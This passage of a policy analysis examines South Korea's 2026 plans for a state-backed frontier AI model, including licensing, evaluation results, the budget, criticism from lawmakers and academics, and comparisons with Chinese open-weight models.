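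When public money helps pay for a model, taxpayers have some claim to use it. Upstage released Solar Open 100B, the model at the centre of the January dispute, under a variant of the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. That fits Bae's promise much better than the old EXAONE terms do. The simplest way to keep the promise would be to require a licence like this from every team that receives support.

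Open models could complicate the data policy, however. Ha wants copyright holders to share in the revenue from AI, but that revenue is hard to record once anyone can download a model and run it privately. The state could avoid the problem by making a single payment when it buys the data, although rights holders might ask for more if they knew the weights would be public.

Openness is harder to justify for the future frontier model. In the August cabinet report, Bae planned to raise the existing project's models to the level of the world's best open models during the second half of 2026, then attempt a frontier model in 2027. In his September post, he called the frontier model a "national strategic asset". A government normally controls who can use a strategic asset, but it can't control who uses a model once the weights are published online.

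On 6 October Bae told the Assembly that new technology from the frontier programme would spread back into the Korean AI industry (김). This is a commitment to share something, at least within Korea. That could mean publishing the weights, licensing them to selected Korean companies, or publishing only smaller models based on them.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping such a model closed. Bae wants it partly for cyber defence, and a model that can find obscure flaws in Korean software could help an attacker who downloaded it. The government also wants private investors to match its stake, and they may expect exclusive rights to sell the model.

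China shows that a government can treat AI as strategic and still leave some of it open. Lee Jin-su, an AI policy official in Bae's ministry, said on 28 October that even China, which has pursued an open-weight strategy, was moving to control exports of its top models (조 (2026), in *[2026 K-오픈소스 AX] 과기정통부 "AI 인프라·모델·활용 경쟁력 강화로 3강 도약"*). But China's draft export controls exempt technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

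How much Korea would gain from secrecy depends on how good its model is. Bae's vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said on 2 October that equalling the richest American companies was unrealistic, and that the programme could aim for roughly the level of China's best models, including its open ones (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). If the model only matches ones anyone can already download, closing it would keep little from attackers and make it less attractive to the Korean companies Bae wants to win over. The case for closing it would be much stronger if tests showed that it could do something dangerous that no downloadable model could.

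## Is the goal affordable and within reach?

On 18 August 2026, Bae's ministry announced the results of the second evaluation in the national foundation model project. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Motif Technologies was eliminated, although its model, Motif 3, scored higher than any of theirs on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many separate tests. Motif 3 scored 47, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). All four Korean teams scored above 31. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

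The ministry kept January's scoring weights, and the four teams averaged 22.5 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 28.8 out of 35 from experts and 17.6 out of 25 from users. Only 4 points separated the best team from the worst on benchmarks, so a large lead on an international index could bring only a small one in the contest. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The expert scores were even closer, with 2.4 points between best and worst, so LG's disputed first place with the experts gave it very little advantage, though 2.4 points might still decide who stays in a contest this close.

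A month earlier, the ministry had told President Lee that it would secure a home-built model roughly on par with the global top ten by the end of the year (박, 2026, *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침*). Motif 3 had arguably just reached that standard when the ministry dropped its makers. The decision makes much more sense if the contest is a search for models that Korean companies will use, as Bae described it in his Facebook post at the end of September, than if it is a search for the most capable Korean model.

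In August, Bae said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Yet on 6 October he told the National Assembly that the second evaluation had cemented South Korea's position as the world's third AI country. He can't rely so heavily on the results of a method he has called out of date.

As minister, Bae has also cited Stanford University's count of eight notable Korean models. Stanford takes its list from Epoch AI, the American research group that recognised all four August entries, so both endorsements come from the same source. A count like this is decent evidence that Korea has several competent developers, but it doesn't show how far they are behind the leaders, a caveat Bae himself made about rankings in June 2025.

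### One contest becomes two programmes

The government now plans two tracks. The existing contest will continue but concentrate on models for particular industries, and its third evaluation should leave two finalists in February 2027. In March 2027 the government intends to start the frontier AI programme, with far more hardware and a new competition for the funding.

Each team in the contest gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, up from around 768 in the first half of 2026. The frontier programme would have at least 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, giving it more than ten times the computing power of a single team. Ryu said on 2 October that the companies and experts consulted by the ministry agreed that handing out extra GPUs under the existing system would not close the gap, and that the country had to concentrate its resources. They are probably right, although companies hoping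 to receive the GPUs were likely to say this anyway.

Bae explained the rest of the change to the Assembly on 23 October, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. His ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. But it decided that ten times as many GPUs would bring accusations of favouring particular companies, so it chose a separate open call. It also switched from grants to equity, so the state would own a stake in whatever it pays for. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the ministry made this switch to share any returns with the public.

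Ryu said the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special purpose company (a firm created for this one project), which company would lead it, or whether foreigners could invest. The two finalists may join the frontier programme or keep the 1,000 GPUs each that they expected for 2027 and work on industrial models. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, notes that companies outside the contest can also compete for the new funding. That is fair to Naver, Kakao and Motif, but less fair to the three teams that have spent more than a year competing for what they thought was the main prize. Ryu said he was considering some incentive for the finalists.

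### From 3.5 trillion won to 16 trillion

The sums in the news look inconsistent, mostly because they cover different things.

| Date in 2026 | Sum in won | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 3.5 trillion | Bae's estimate of the investment that frontier AI needs |
| 1 September | 5.6 trillion | The ministry's whole 2027 budget line for top-tier models and technology |
| 1 September | 4.65 trillion | GPUs (3.85 trillion) and training data (0.8 trillion) within that line |
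| 2 October | 4.7 trillion | The state's planned equity investment |
| 23 October | 16 trillion | About 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors |

The July estimate comes from 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026), and the September breakdown from 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The 4.6 and 4.7 trillion won that politicians and journalists quote are almost certainly the same money, since the GPUs and data add up to 4.65 trillion, which some round down to 4.6 and others up to 4.7. Ryu also gives a looser figure of "about 5 trillion", which was probably used to reach the total of 16 trillion.

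President Lee repeated the figure of 4.7 trillion won in early November, on top of 21.3 trillion for AI, chips and data centres, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). On 2 December the Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget for 2027, after the parties agreed to cut the projects of a new Future Fund, which pays for AI among many other things, from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) gives no separate figure for frontier AI in the final deal, so the 4.7 trillion is the government's request, and the programme may get somewhat less.

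The GPU funding comes to 385 million won (roughly $285,000) per GPU. That looks high for the chips alone, so it presumably also covers servers and networking.

The ministry wants about one trillion tokens of high-quality data for 800 billion won, or 0.8 won per token. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a short word or part of one. At that price, a document of 1,000 tokens, a page or two, would cost 800 won, or about 60 American cents. That is far too much for text scraped from the web, but it is also far too little to pay an expert to write something new, since 800 won buys less than five minutes of work at South Korea's minimum wage. The plan seems to depend on buying specialist text that already exists, or on generating data by machine and paying people to check some of it. A trillion tokens would also not be enough on their own, since Alibaba trained Qwen3,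 a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion.

South Korea should be able to afford the state's share of 4.7 trillion won, which is less than 0.6 percent of one year's budget. The 11 trillion won from private investors is much less certain. Ryu has said that companies must put in an amount "corresponding" to the state's, which sounds like an equal amount, but 11 trillion is more than twice the state's share. In these accounts, no investor has publicly committed to that sum.

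Being able to afford the programme does not mean that South Korea can afford to compete at the frontier. The full 16 trillion won is about $12 billion, over a period that the ministry has not fixed. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so it spent about $17.6 billion. Much of that went on serving customers, which a Korean laboratory would not have to do on the same scale. Still, Anthropic spent more in that quarter than the Korean programme hopes to raise in total, and at that rate it would spend the equivalent of the state's share in under three weeks.

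Bae's own estimate of the cost has risen too. In February 2025, speaking for LG, he thought 100 billion won and 2,000 GPUs would be enough to match OpenAI's o3. The government's request is nearly 50 times that. His earlier estimate was for matching one existing model, and leading developers have since released much better ones.

### Should the state be doing this at all?

Ahn Cheol-soo, the politician who founded the security company AhnLab, thinks South Korea should build specialised AI instead. That would be cheaper, because a specialised model can start from an existing general one. The budget for "AI for Everyone", the public chatbot service, gives some idea of how much cheaper useful AI can be. The ministry has budgeted 250 billion won for the service in 2027, which an official said would rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and support 10 million users a day.

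Bae partly agrees with Ahn, since competition is now turning towards industrial models and he accepts that many jobs don't need a huge one. He goes further because he wants AI for cyber defence and for problems nobody has solved. Ahn seems right about nearly all the factory, bank and office uses Bae discusses, but his argument is weaker on cyber defence, where finding an unfamiliar flaw takes general reasoning that a small model may not have.

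Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, makes almost the opposite criticism. He expects that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the ones from the contest, so he doubts that the country needs both. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) also reports Bae's answer that the two tracks serve different needs. Bae is right that a bank may prefer a small, fast model, but developers routinely use a large model to train smaller ones, so a single well-funded programme could supply both. The better argument for two tracks is that the contest provides a fallback if the frontier programme, which has no team yet, fails. Closing the contest now would also waste work that has produced usable models.

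Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, wants the government to define its goal and say how long it expects to take. He points out that the first project was also an attempt to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He would also consider upgrading existing models, and he warns against paying twice for datasets and other resources. That duplication should be easy to avoid, since the ministry already buys data for the contest's teams to share and could require the frontier programme to use it before spending 800 billion won on more.

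The government says it needs a second project because AI advanced faster than it had expected, especially after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected this explanation on 30 September. He wrote that American and Chinese AI were already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". Han has a point. The original target was 95 percent of leading models' performance, which moved with every new release, so the officials who wrote it plainly expected progress. They seem to have misjudged its speed, as did many people outside the Korean government. Spreading scarce GPUs across five teams was a more avoidable error. Bae had warned against spreading money thinly in February 2025, when he was at LG.

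### Who decided?

At the audit on 6 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said some people were already comparing the project to Daejang-dong, a property scandal in which private developers made enormous profits from a public scheme. He asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won and where the records were. Bae replied that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with finance officials and the president's office. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, also reports him saying that the project was at the ideas stage and that officials had not written up some of the minutes. This is a poor answer, because the cabinet had approved the budget proposal five weeks before.

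Park raised the subject again on 23 October, arguing that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group, and that the government might pressure businesses to supply the 11 trillion. Bae said that the president had not ordered the programme, that the ministry had handed over everything it had formally recorded, and that the open call and the switch to equity were meant to prevent favouritism.

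These are real safeguards, and so is the financial review that the state-owned Korea Development Bank must carry out before the government invests. They would be more convincing with published selection criteria and named judges, especially because LG, Bae's former employer, is an obvious candidate.

Park also asked for a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to finance officials on 29 May. Bae said those officials objected to releasing it because there was no precedent, but that Park's office could inspect it. That date is two weeks before Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the draft already included the frontier programme, the cutoff cannot have been the original reason for the programme, though it may well have helped win support for it.

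The columnist Yoo (2026), in *Turning AI promises into lasting capabilities*, accepts that dependence on foreign technology raises legitimate concerns that justify a serious national strategy. But he objects that it is unclear how the government makes major decisions and how it will measure success.

### What Kimi K3 proves

Bae's main reply to the charge that South Korea can't afford to build a frontier model is that Chinese companies have come close to the frontier cheaply. At his July 2026 press conference, he cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example and said Korea should attempt a frontier model alongside the existing contest. Moonshot and Alibaba had just released very large models, and *美 턱밑까지 추격한 中 AI…'키미 쇼크'에 韓도 프론티어 AI 승부수* (오동현, 심지혜 and 윤현성, 2026) presents the Korean plan as a response to them.

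Kimi K3 shows that a company without an American budget can build a strong model, but it is harder to tell how much it cost. 서's account of the press conference has no figure, and such figures usually leave a lot out. DeepSeek's estimate of less than $6 million for V3 covered the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Moonshot also had several earlier Kimi models to learn from.

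The Moonshot example also fits the Korean budget a little poorly. If Moonshot succeeded through skill more than hardware, South Korea should worry most about finding and keeping skilled people. The ministry proposes 25 billion won for frontier AI talent and 3.85 trillion won for GPUs, about 150 times as much. These figures understate what the country will spend on people, because companies pay their own engineers, but a large cluster is not much use without a team that can run it. Bae's best evidence on talent is the contest, since even an industry official who criticised its design told Nam that it had expanded the pool of talent.

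### Aiming for China's best

Ryu gave the most realistic account of the goal on 2 October, when he ruled out matching the richest American companies. In the interview published by 안, he said about 5 trillion won from the state and corresponding private money could pay for a model close to China's open models and its top models. He said such a model could solve a great many problems, and officials were asking experts what performance would persuade taxpayers that the money had been well spent.

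This concession is sensible given the sums involved, but Bae doesn't seem to have fully adopted it. Four days later, he wrote that the frontier effort should reach the world's best reasoning and problem-solving. An investor deciding whether to contribute to the 11 trillion won would want to know which position reflects the programme's goal.

Even the easier target has moved a long way since. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test, against 33 percent for its predecessor, after Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. By 3 December the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*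 (2026).

China's top models may also be becoming less open. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claims can rival the leading American models, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Ryu mentioned China's open models and its top models together, and the ministry will have to choose between them if the closed models pull ahead.

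All this happened before the programme had chosen any companies. Ryu planned to invite applications once the Assembly had approved the budget, and the development bank's review will take a long time. Even if work starts in March 2027, the winners must install the GPUs and train a model, so a first result before the end of that year would be quick. By then they will probably be trying to match a Chinese model two or three releases newer than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

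Motif placed tenth with a fraction of the planned hardware, which suggests that a Korean team could get within about a year of China's best. Staying that close would require new funding every year or two, but the government has so far asked for one large investment.
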